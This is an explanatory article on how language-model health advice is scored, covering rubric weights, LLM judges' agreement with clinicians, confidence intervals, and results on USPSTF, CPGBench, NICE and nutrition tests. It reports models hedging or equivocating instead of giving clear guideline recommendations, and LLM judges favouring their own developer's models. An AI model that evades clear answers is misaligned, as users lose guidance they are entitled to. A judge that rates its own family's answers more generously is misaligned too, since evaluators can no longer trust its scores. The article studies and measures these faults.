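The choice of weights does not always affect scores much. The health-checkup rubric weights numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times as heavily as its other five parts. When its developers gave all seven parts equal weight, the average answer's score changed by only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 2. A much larger change was unlikely because the original weights differed so little.

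Deciding which points apply is easy to get wrong. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to test how well language models explain a hospital stay to a simulated patient who is about to go home. One item on the checklist was whether the model had discussed the procedures performed. But the researchers decided whether this item applied by using a broader record of treatments, which included medicines. A model could therefore lose points for not discussing a procedure that never took place, and scores were lower for patients treated with medicines alone.

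To separate the contrary answer from the hedged one, a scorer can subtract penalties for dangerous statements:

*S* = (Σ *wᵢxᵢ* − Σ *pⱼdⱼ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *pⱼ* is the penalty for dangerous statement *j*, and *dⱼ* is 1 if the answer contains that statement and 0 otherwise. If telling the man he doesn't need the scan carries a penalty of 3, the contrary answer's score falls to (2 − 3) ÷ 7 = −0.14.

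However, good points can still make up for a dangerous one. Suppose that a thorough answer makes all five points on the checklist but also tells the man to stop his blood pressure tablets if the scan is normal. With the same penalty it scores (7 − 3) ÷ 7 = 0.57, exactly as much as the clear answer. It is therefore better to report contradictions separately:

*R* = answers that contradict the recommendation at least once ÷ all answers scored

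For the three invented answers in the table, *R* is 1 ÷ 3. This rate would miss the advice about the tablets, because the aneurysm recommendation doesn't mention them. Jang and colleagues dealt with this problem by splitting everything the model told the patient into single claims. An LLM judge compared each claim with the hospital's discharge note and separately rated whether the claim was medically sound. A harmful claim was a "Wrong Instruction" if it contradicted the note and "Unsafe Advice" if it concerned something the note left out.

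Readers need to know whether a study counted contradictions by claim or by answer, because counting by claim gives much lower rates. If 1% of claims contradict the guideline and each answer contains 20 claims, about 18% of answers will include at least one contradiction, assuming the contradictions fall at random.

### Kappa, and the answers it leaves out

Someone has to apply these rules to thousands of answers, and in large studies that is usually an LLM judge. Researchers check the judge by having people score a sample of the same answers. The plain percentage of agreement flatters the judge when most answers deserve the same score, since two raters who each said "match" nine times out of ten would agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Kappa corrects for this:

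κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Tan and colleagues checked their judge on 600 answers from eight models to 75 conversations. Clinicians and postgraduate medical students scored each answer 0 for no match, 0.5 for a partial match or 1 for a full match. The judge could give only 0 or 1. In the detection task, models had to find the guideline recommendation in a finished conversation between a doctor and a patient. The human raters and the judge agreed on a score of 0 for 9% of the detection answers and a score of 1 for 47%. They gave opposite scores to another 3% (1% in one direction and 2% in the other).

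These figures add up to 59%, and the published kappa is based on them alone. Within that group, the judge and the human raters agreed on 56 out of every 59 answers, or 94.9%. One side gave a 0 to 10 of the 59 and the other to 11. By chance, both would give a 0 to (10 ÷ 59) × (11 ÷ 59) = 3.2% of answers, and both would give a 1 to (49 ÷ 59) × (48 ÷ 59) = 67.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 70.7%, and

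κ = (0.949 − 0.707) ÷ (1 − 0.707) = 0.83

Tan and colleagues report 0.84, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

Human raters called the remaining 41% of answers partial matches, and the judge gave a 1 to about four in five of these. They can be included by counting them all as matches or all as non-matches. The next table does this for detection and for the "adherence" task, in which the model itself had to write the doctor's next reply. Human raters called about 44% of the adherence answers partial matches.

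| Task | Partial matches left out (published kappa) | Counted as matches | Counted as non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.84 | 0.56 | about 0.3 |
| Adherence | 0.70 | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |

Neither recalculation gives the "true" kappa, because the judge could not give a middle score. But the published values cover only the answers that people found clear-cut. A person might call the hedged answer about the aneurysm a partial match, so a kappa of 0.84 is no evidence about how the judge would score it.

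The lack of clarity in such answers explains only part of the difficulty, since people scored adherence, the task closest to giving advice, fairly consistently. When a second group of people rescored 150 of the answers, the two groups reached a kappa of 0.81 for adherence and 0.53 for detection.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Johnson and Gaissmaier report even higher kappas, 0.89 for the first round and 0.94 for the second, but these measure how well a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with itself when it rated every answer twice. A judge that wrongly accepted every answer containing the word "ultrasound" would do so both times and still reach a kappa of 1.

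The two values are still useful, because a judge that contradicted itself would be worthless, but they don't show that a doctor would have agreed with the ratings. Johnson and Gaissmaier acknowledge that LLM raters may differ from experts, and say they lacked the resources to have people rate thousands of answers, though a few hundred would have been enough for a useful check.

Agreement between LLM judges and experts depends heavily on the expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement of 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of these studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) had two people review 100 answers to questions about medical records. The judge reached a kappa of 0.957 with the reviewer who required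 complete agreement on substance, but only 0.572 with the one who accepted a correct core. The strict reviewer passed 13% of the answers and the lenient one 26%. Calculating kappa cannot determine which of these two scoring rules to use.

LLM judges can also be too generous. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models detected that something was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians judged 52% appropriate, while four LLM judges rated between 66% and 84% appropriate. The LLM judges' kappas with the majority view of three doctors, one of them Afrasyab, were between 0.20 and 0.43. Many of the deletions had left a question that the model could still answer, but the difference between judges and doctors grew when Afrasyab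 removed the unsuitable cases.

Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour models from their own developer. For GPT-5.5, the advantage was about ten percentage points, enough to change which model looked safest. The sample was small, but the same bias could have affected the two guideline studies. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o and GPT-5, among others. Johnson and Gaissmaier had an OpenAI model rate its own answers and those of related models, although an Anthropic model still came first in their second round. Using several judges from different developers reduces this bias, but judges can share the same mistakes, so their agreement cannot replace a comparison with clinicians.

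Ratings of harm are the hardest to get right. Jang and colleagues showed three physicians 80 claims without revealing the judge's ratings. The judge had rated 35 of the claims as harmful, but a majority of the physicians agreed on only 17 of those. In many of the other cases, the physicians saw the same flaw but considered it less than ideal, not dangerous. One wrote that a stated length of treatment was "too definitive". The physicians did not always agree with each other either, with a kappa for clinical soundness of 0.589, compared with 0.412 between the judge and the physicians.

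The harm rates that Jang and colleagues report could be too low, even if their judge flags harm too often. They conclude from the excess flags that the rates are more likely to be too high, but this doesn't follow, because the judge may also miss harms. Physicians reviewed 30 claims that the judge had rated as appropriate and that the discharge note didn't address, and they found 4 harmful (13%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 30%). In ordinary use, a judge passes far more claims than it flags. Suppose it flags 20 claims in 1,000 and half of those are false alarms. If 5% of the other 980 are harmful, it has raised 10 false alarms and missed 49 harms. Thirty claims of one type are too few to establish that this happens, but they are enough to show that the published rates shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

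### The precision of 122 matches in 139 tests

Even with a perfect judge, a score from a limited number of questions is uncertain. The best model in Johnson and Gaissmaier's second round matched the panel in 122 of 139 tests, or 87.8%. For scores of 0 or 1, Miller gives the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically vary by chance, as

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.878 × 0.122 ÷ 139) = 0.028

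The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.4 percentage points, to each side, so it runs from 82.3% to 93.2%. Afrasyab uses Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples and for results near 0% or 100%. Here it gives a similar range, from 81.3% to 92.2%.

The interval treats the questions as a random sample of all the questions that might have been asked. Johnson and Gaissmaier tested every recommendation on the list, so the interval is more useful for predicting how the model would do on similar questions than for describing this list. The interval also treats the questions as unrelated, although the 142 recommendations cover only 90 topics. A model that does well on one of the four aneurysm recommendations will probably do well on the others, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval indicates.

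The interval does not account for errors by the judge. The total is 139 rather than 142 because Johnson and Gaissmaier left out three answers on which the judge's two ratings differed. Including them would have only a small effect, putting the result between 85.9% and 88.0% depending on how they were scored. A judge that systematically accepted hedged answers could shift the result much further, and adding more questions would not reveal it.

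The difference between two models' scores is also uncertain. The second-best model matched the panel in 113 of 139 tests, 6.5 percentage points below the best model. If the two results were unrelated, the interval for the difference would run from −2.0 to 14.9 points, so the order could be due to chance. But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 0.4 and 12.5 points, which just excludes zero. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

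### Why ten answers to one question are not ten tests

The formula above assumes that each answer provides fresh evidence, so it understates the margin when each question is asked ten times. With 142 questions, that gives 1,420 answers, and the formula would put the margin at 1.7 percentage points instead of 5.4. But a model that has learned the aneurysm recommendation incorrectly will probably repeat the mistake when asked again. A hundred answers to that question would show precisely how the model handles aneurysm screening, but not how it handles the flu vaccine.

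The size of the error depends on how closely answers to the same question resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance compared with independent answers:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.8, ten answers per question give a design effect of 8.2. The 1,420 answers then carry about as much information as 173 independent ones, and the margin is 4.9 points, half a point narrower than with one answer per question.

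The correct method is to average the scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller calculates that, in a test where difficulty is evenly spread and the model's answers vary a good deal, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

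Johnson and Gaissmaier tested some prompting styles with three wordings of each question, which gave 426 tests per model and style. Because these tests covered only 142 recommendations, an interval calculated as if there were 426 separate questions would be too narrow.

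## Test questions and conversations drawn from whole guideline collections

The best model in Johnson and Gaissmaier's study agreed with the USPSTF's 142 recommendations 87.8% of the time. The best model in Tan and colleagues' study scored 63.2% on 32,155 recommendations collected from many countries. The results differ because of the models' age, the kinds of recommendation, and what a model had to do to get an answer right.

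### All 142 USPSTF recommendations, a year apart

In late spring and early summer 2025, Johnson and Gaissmaier put their 142 questions to 28 models from five developers. A year later they put the same questions to ten models. Across all models, the share of answers that matched the panel rose from 55.1% to 67.7%. The highest score rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the lowest from 45.2% to 50.4%.

The two averages are not directly comparable, because the first round included many small or ageing models and the second included only the strongest available from each developer. But three models were tested in both rounds, and their scores changed by at most two percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 59.4% and then 60.4%, Llama 4 Maverick 57.6% and then 55.6%, and Llama 4 Scout 49.6% and then 50.4%. The test had therefore not become easier, and the improvement came from new models. Without the three repeated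 models, the second-round average is 72.9%.

| Developer | Best model in 2025 | Match | Best model in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 62.2% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | GPT-5.5 | 81.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 66.9% | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 75.9% |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Super 49B | 59.4% | Nemotron Super 49B, version 1.5 | 69.1% |
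| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | Llama 4 Maverick | 55.6% |

In 2025, the best models from all five developers scored within ten percentage points of each other. By 2026, the range was 32 points. Model size was a poor predictor of scores in the first round. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of that generation, scored 45.3%, 17 points below the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

Scores also varied by topic. In the second round, models matched the panel in 83.6% of tests on infectious diseases and 83.2% on cancer, but only 58.6% on mental health and substance abuse and 48.9% on metabolic, nutritional and endocrine conditions. Some topic scores are based on very few recommendations. The mental health figure seems to be based on three, and the highest first-round score, 92.9% for perinatal care, is based on one.

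### Why grade C scored highest and grade I lowest

The differences between grades are larger than those between most topics.

| Grade | Recommendations | Match in 2025 | Match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (offer) | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B (offer) | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C (offer selectively) | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D (discourage) | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I (insufficient evidence) | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

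Models did best on grade C, which seems odd because it requires the finest judgement. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute this to the models' tendency to hedge. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that the grade for bowel cancer screening changes with age: B from 45 to 49, A from 50 to 75 and C above 75. Suppose a model tells everyone that screening has benefits and drawbacks and that they should decide with their doctor. For a man of 80, this is close to what the panel recommends. For a man of 60 it is evasive, though a lenient scorer may still accept it. A model that always answers this way will do very well on grade C even if it has learned nothing about the evidence.

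The same habit produces poor answers on I statements, because the user gets a list of considerations and a referral without learning that the evidence is insufficient.

I statements make up 41% of the list, and the rates in the table imply that they account for about three-quarters of all mismatches in 2026, so they dominate the overall score. On the other 84 recommendations, the ten models agreed with the panel about 86% of the time. The most common fault is failing to say that evidence is lacking, so the overall average of 67.7% does not mean that one answer in three steers people away from care they should have. This fault still matters because it can lead people to seek or refuse a test for reasons the evidence does not support.

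### What changes when the user words the question differently

Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute most mismatches to equivocation, which their rating model detected in 98% of the 2025 answers and 85% of the 2026 answers. But 55% of the 2025 answers matched the panel, so more than half of the answers in that round must have both equivocated and matched. Equivocation was so common in that round that it can hardly explain why some answers matched and others didn't.

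The second round provides better evidence, because Johnson and Gaissmaier also tried five other ways of asking. One dropped the statement that the user wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. An iterative prompt showed the model its first answer and asked for something clearer or more definite. The other three were few-shot prompts, which include sample questions and answers; chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step; and role-based prompts, which give it a part to play. The next table shows averages for all ten models, calculated from the published results for each model.

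| Way of asking | Match, all ten models | Match, best model | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question with disclaimer | 67.7% | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 84.7% |
| No disclaimer | 69.9% | 87.8% (GPT-5.5) | 50.8% |
| Iterative | 70.2% | 90.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 64.7% |
| Few-shot | 69.5% | 86.2% (GPT-5.5) | 98.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 81.5% | 96.0% (GPT-5.5) | 72.3% |
| Role-based | 75.9% | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 68.8% |

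Agreement did not rise as hedging fell, as it should have if hedging caused most of the mismatches. Few-shot prompts produced almost twice as much hedging as questions without the disclaimer, but nearly the same agreement. Chain-of-thought prompts raised agreement by 14 points, although most answers still contained hedging. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning makes answers more likely to reflect the quality of the evidence, as an I statement requires, but the published results do not give agreement by grade for each prompt style.

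Equivocation may still explain particular answers, but the label is very broad. It covers an answer that argues both sides without reaching a conclusion, and one that gives a view and then suggests more reading. Johnson and Gaissmaier defend grouping these together, arguing that the user cannot treat either answer as final.

The top model in the table also depended on whether the question included the three sentences of disclaimer. With the disclaimer, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 122 of 139 (87.8%), while GPT-5.5 scored 81.3%. Without it, GPT-5.5 reached the same top score and Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 80.6%. A ranking based on only one wording would therefore put the wrong model first for users who ask the other way.

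An ordinary user would also not get GPT-5.5's 96%, because three other AI products had rewritten each question as a chain-of-thought, few-shot or role-based prompt. Few people asking about a scan would write such a prompt. The plain question without a disclaimer is closest to normal use, and with it the ten models scored between 43.3% and 87.8%.

### Knowing the grade

Johnson and Gaissmaier also asked the models to grade each service using the panel's five letter grades, which left no room for hedging. In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.1, gave the panel's grade in 85.9% of cases, and in 2026 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 94.4%. The average across models was 62.9% in 2025 and 79.7% in 2026.

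GPT-4.1 assigned the correct grade 86% of the time but gave matching advice only 59% of the time, so on many topics it could identify the panel's grade but did not reflect it in its advice. This resembles the gap between knowledge and practice among the clinicians in rural Sichuan.

The comparison needs some care because the panel publishes its grades, and a model may have memorised the letter without being able to explain what it means for a patient. Not every model scored higher on grading, either. An earlier version of NVIDIA's Nemotron gave the right letter in 33.8% of cases but matching advice in 59.4%. This is possible because the advice was judged only as a match or not, while the letter had to be one of five. Most grading errors again concerned I statements.

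### Lost clarity or proper caution

Johnson and Gaissmaier at first thought that hedging wastes the work of the USPSTF. The panel exists to give clear guidance on questions that most people cannot settle for themselves. If a model surrounds a firm recommendation with considerations on both sides, it creates doubt about a question on which the experts have little.

A reviewer of their article argued the opposite, and they came to take that view seriously. The reviewer's argument was that a chatbot has no authority to direct anyone's care. Leaving the decision open and suggesting a conversation with a doctor may encourage people to learn more and take part in the decision, and it avoids replacing clinical advice. On this view, an answer is good enough if it shares the general direction of the panel's recommendation.

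An answer from Claude Opus 4.8 about syphilis screening in pregnancy suggests that users can get both a clear recommendation and a referral. It began with "Yes", cited the panel and its grade A, and explained that an infected mother can pass the disease to the fetus. It then suggested talking to the obstetric provider, who could take account of local infection rates and explain the test. The rating model classified this answer as a recommendation. In the breastfeeding answer described earlier, by contrast, the referral was about whether to have counselling at all.

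The harm from hedging also depends on the recommendation's grade. A pregnant woman who puts off a syphilis test because an answer called it a personal choice may lose the chance of early treatment, while a man of 80 who postpones a decision about bowel screening gives up a small expected benefit. Johnson and Gaissmaier did not study real users, so their results cannot show whether cautious answers send people to a doctor or leave them undecided.

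### CPGBench: conversations cut off before the advice

People seldom state their age, history and question in a single sentence. Tan and colleagues therefore tested models on CPGBench, a collection of longer, synthetic conversations in English, German and Chinese. They gathered 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms, and used GPT-4o to discard position papers and consensus statements. After removing anything from before 2015, they had 3,418 guidelines. Almost two-thirds of the recommendations came from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany.

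One of the examples in their instructions concerns adults with Down syndrome who have no symptoms of diabetes. The guideline recommends a blood test for type 2 diabetes every three years from the age of 30. The procedure turns such a recommendation into a test in five steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts the recommendation from the guideline and records whom it concerns, what to do and for what purpose.
2. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a natural conversation in which a doctor gives this advice to a patient. It places a marker next to the sentence that contains the advice.
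3. A program checks that the marker is there and that the patient spoke immediately before it. If not, DeepSeek-R1 writes the conversation again.
4. The program deletes the doctor's turn with the marker and everything after it. What remains ends with the patient's last message.
5. The tested model receives this fragment, without further instructions, and writes the next reply. An LLM judge gives the reply a 1 if it contains the recommendation's essential idea and a 0 if it doesn't.

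In the Down syndrome example, the sample reply promises some blood tests, a physical exam and a regular screening plan, but it scores 0 because it mentions neither diabetes nor the three-year interval.

Tan and colleagues also gave each model the uncut conversations, without markers, for two further measures. The model had to list the guideline recommendations in each conversation and name the documents those recommendations came from. The table gives the results for all eight models. "Applied" is what Tan and colleagues call adherence.

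| Model | Recognised | Named the source | Applied | Applied, safety-critical subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
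| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Every model recognised far more recommendations than it applied, which Tan and colleagues call a know-do gap. But recognition is weak evidence of knowledge, because the doctor in the conversation has just given the advice and a careful reader with no medical training could pick out much of it. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recognition score, possibly helped by having written the conversations. Llama 3 8B recognised about as much as GPT-5 but applied a third as much, which is easier to explain if recognition mostly measures reading comprehension.

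The scores for naming sources are low partly because the grading is strict. Under the judge's instructions, "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" is marked wrong because the real title also includes the delivery of colposcopy services. Even so, a user who asks one of these models where its advice comes from will usually not get the correct document. GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, but it failed seven times in ten.

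The judge sometimes scored application leniently. One guideline recommends tebentafusp, a drug for an eye cancer. GPT-4o mentioned only that "immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be an option. The judge accepted this because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy, although the answer would not have told a patient the drug's name.

This case was one of 20 that Tan and colleagues inspected because GPT-4o appeared to follow guidelines newer than the model. Often it did so only because the new edition repeated the old one, as with yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or over. A model can therefore score well on recent guidelines without having learned what changed in them.

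The safety-critical subset contains 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could lead to severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours to days. A language model selected them, with instructions to include doubtful cases. All eight models recognised these recommendations more often than the rest, but applied them 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points less often than the full set. That drop is small, but it is more worrying that even GPT-5 left out the essential idea in nearly four of ten replies involving these recommendations.

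The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released several successors. Johnson and Gaissmaier's scores rose between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that current models would do considerably better. The smaller models' scores are weak evidence of how the chatbots most people use would perform.

### When the best next reply is a question

Some of those omissions may not have been mistakes. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had headaches for a week and asks what to take. A good doctor would probably ask about her age, pregnancy, other medicines and warning signs before recommending anything. If the deleted turn named a painkiller, a model that asked these questions first would score 0, even if it named the same painkiller one message later.

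The judge's instructions allow replies to ask questions. In one example, a patient wants to talk about testing for sexually transmitted infections. The sample reply asks about symptoms and recent sexual activity but also lists the common tests, and it scores 1. The rule therefore favours replies that both ask and advise, and such replies can be long.

Tan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They had clinicians review 1,500 conversations and judge whether the recommendation was reasonable to expect in the next reply. In every region, more than 92% of conversations got full marks, so the conversations were probably not often cut off at an absurd point. But asking a question could have been equally reasonable, and the clinicians did not have to judge whether it was.

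In the same review, a second group of clinicians rated 300 of the conversations, and the kappa for this judgement was only 0.29. Tan and colleagues attribute the low kappa to nearly all scores being high, and even so the two groups gave identical scores in 86.6% of cases. The clinicians also found minor faults in 55.5% of the full conversations, including that the simulated doctor had collected too little information. In some conversations, the doctor whose advice served as the correct answer may therefore have given it too early.

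Tan and colleagues do not report how many failed replies consisted of questions, so it is unknown how much this lowered the scores. It could not easily explain the differences between models unless better models ask fewer questions. The fairest reading is that GPT-5 gave the recommended advice immediately in 63.2% of conversations and would eventually have given it in more, though how many more was not measured.

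A model that asks questions may still give the wrong advice. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the text of the relevant guideline with each case, so that none had to rely on memory. In one version of the test, the models read a complete case description, and in the other they questioned a simulated patient, one question per turn, until they were ready to decide. The table shows the share of correct final decisions for four of the models.

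| Model | Complete case | Model asks the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |

Part of the fall comes from the rules of the test. GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of its conversations in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% but still lost 30 points. It asked questions in the wrong order, repeated them or missed a step in the guideline, though it sometimes still reached the right decision. These models were much better at using facts than at finding out which facts they needed.

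So a test that supplies everything in the question probably overstates a model's ability, and one that scores only the next reply may understate it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) argues that health tests in general may overestimate how much models help people, because they assume that users know what to mention. It also cites work in which models performed worse when instructed to ask clarifying questions. Johnson and Gaissmaier's questions always state the relevant age and history, which is another reason models score higher on them than on CPGBench.

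### Applying a guideline that the model has in front of it

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between recognising advice and applying it, using a fairer comparison than CPGBench's. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, they collected 1,709 cases in which a guideline had changed. They showed each of 14 models the old recommendation and the new evidence, then asked for updated advice. A language model judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the new recommendation.

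The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and fully applied 77.9%. The open models, which anyone can download, fully applied between 50.7% and 67.5%. Larger models in the same family usually did better on both measures, but none significantly narrowed the gap between recognising changes and fully applying them.

In tests with one small model, Qwen3-4B, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes in which a revision replaced one recommendation with another, but fully applied only 41.1%. Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. Changes in strength, such as from "should" to "may", are easy to overlook and can matter a good deal to the patient.

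An answer that does not fully apply a guideline can still be clinically correct, so a strict checklist and a safety review would rate the same answers quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.6% on clinical correctness alone. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, chosen to include many weak ones, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were not wrong.

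### Three generations on British guidelines

Johnson and Gaissmaier compared models a year apart. Khattak and Townend (2026), in *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines*, looked further back, testing 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that dated from 2022 to 2024. They wrote 201 clinical scenarios based on 43 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England. The scenarios covered conditions including heart disease, high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. The models had to recommend medicines strictly according to NICE, and an automated system scored their 118,992 recommendations.

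The score was F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct medicines that the model recommends:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose NICE recommends four medicines and a model names five, of which three are right. Precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. A model cannot raise its F1 by listing as many drugs as possible, because each wrong one lowers precision. The judge in CPGBench, by contrast, looked only for the recommended idea and did not systematically penalize unnecessary additions.

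| Year | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.7% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 73.0% |

The jump in 2024 came with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. This fits the effect of chain-of-thought prompts on the USPSTF questions, although the two tests have little else in common. The most recent models all improved further when they could look up the current NICE text during the test.

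Accuracy fell for patients with several conditions, and even the best models occasionally suggested dangerous treatments. Such patients are common, and guidelines for single diseases serve them least well. Khattak and Townend presented the work at a cardiology meeting in November 2025 and published it as a three-page item. The item doesn't report how often the models made dangerous suggestions, so a reader cannot tell whether these became rarer as F1 rose.

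Newer models nevertheless generally did better than older ones where a comparison is possible. Best scores rose on the NICE scenarios between 2022 and 2024 and on the USPSTF questions between 2025 and 2026, and in CPGBench GPT-5 applied 21 percentage points more of the recommendations than GPT-4o. The only exception is recognition, where GPT-5 scored 3 points below GPT-4o. An assessment of AI health advice from two years ago therefore describes the newest models poorly, though it is still accurate for any old model that remains in use.

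### Why children's topics score lowest in one test and well in another

On the USPSTF questions, models did worst on recommendations for children, matching the panel in 22.1% of these tests in 2025 and 36.5% in 2026. In CPGBench, however, paediatrics was among the specialties where models applied recommendations most often. Paediatrics made up 19.4% of the collection, the largest share of any specialty, so a few unusual guidelines are unlikely to explain the result.

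The mix of grades accounts for much of the contrast. Good studies of screening and counselling are scarce in paediatric primary care, so a higher share of the USPSTF's recommendations for children than for adults are I statements, according to the review article *USPSTF perspective on evidence-based preventive recommendations for children*. The panel has found insufficient evidence on screening children for raised blood lead (National Academies, *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention*, 2022) and on screening 10- to 18-year-olds for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Mabry-Hernandez and Grossman describe similar gaps for cognitive, emotional and behavioural problems, where doctors lack well-tested screening tools and good evidence on early treatment. Models matched the panel in only 26.3% of the 2026 tests on development and behaviour.

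However, the grades cannot fully explain the low paediatric scores. Models matched I statements of all kinds in 28.3% of tests in 2025 and 40.7% in 2026, both higher than the figures for children. The paediatric scores would therefore be slightly lower than expected even if every paediatric recommendation were an I statement, and the shortfall would be larger if some had better grades. For example, if one in five had a grade of B and the rest were I statements, models that matched the B recommendations at the usual 2025 rate of 72.9% would have had to match the I statements only about 9% of the time to score 22.1% overall.

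Something besides the grade must therefore make these questions harder. Other bodies may recommend a check on which the USPSTF takes no position, so a model that repeats their advice to a parent would be marked wrong even though it is following a guideline. Models may also be less likely to tell a parent that nobody knows whether a check helps. The published results do not separate grade from age group, so both explanations are guesses.

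CPGBench contains few recommendations of this kind, because Tan and colleagues extracted statements that name an action and a goal. Their sources included the Canadian Paediatric Society and the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, which write for clinicians who have to act when they see a child. The lenient scoring of advice against an action may also have helped, and general encouragement could satisfy a recommendation to support carers.

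Tan and colleagues recorded the strength of each recommendation where the guideline stated it, but they report results by region and specialty, not by strength, so the two collections can't yet be compared grade by grade. For now, the 36.5% is best understood as measuring how well models admit ignorance about children's preventive care, while the higher CPGBench result measures how well they tell clinicians and parents what to do.

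## Nutrition cases scored by specialists

The answer to each USPSTF question is yes, no or unknown. But diet advice often comes as a meal plan, which can follow the right principle and still get the quantities wrong. For example, a chatbot might warn a woman against crash diets and give her a menu that it says provides 1,500 kcal a day, when the meals add up to only 1,100. A reader who didn't add up the calories would miss the error.

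In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the anonymized details of six women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, and asked for three-day meal plans with the weight of every food and the daily totals. A dietitian who did not know which chatbot had written each menu entered the foods into nutrition software. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the energy in its menus by an average of 531 kcal a day. For each of the six women, it wrote a plan that stated at least 1,400 kcal a day but supplied less than 1,200. Diets that low call for professional supervision.

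To score a meal plan, a dietitian has to convert portions such as "one bowl" into grams, look up the nutrients in each food, add them up and compare the totals with the person's needs, which are themselves estimated from weight, age and activity. A plan may fail because its foods don't add up to the stated total, or because that total is wrong for the person. Checking one plan also gives little assurance about the next. When Çalık and colleagues repeated each request, most of the chatbots reproduced their plans poorly.

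### Menus with too little food

AI-written menus often provide too few calories, even when the user names a target. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (Dobrowolski, 2026) examined 35-day menus that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each wrote for 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day. All nine sets fell short, typically by 284 to 546 kcal a day. ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus averaged 1,711 kcal, and only one of the 35 daily menus reached the target. None of the menus met the Polish requirement for vitamin D, though few foods contain much of it.

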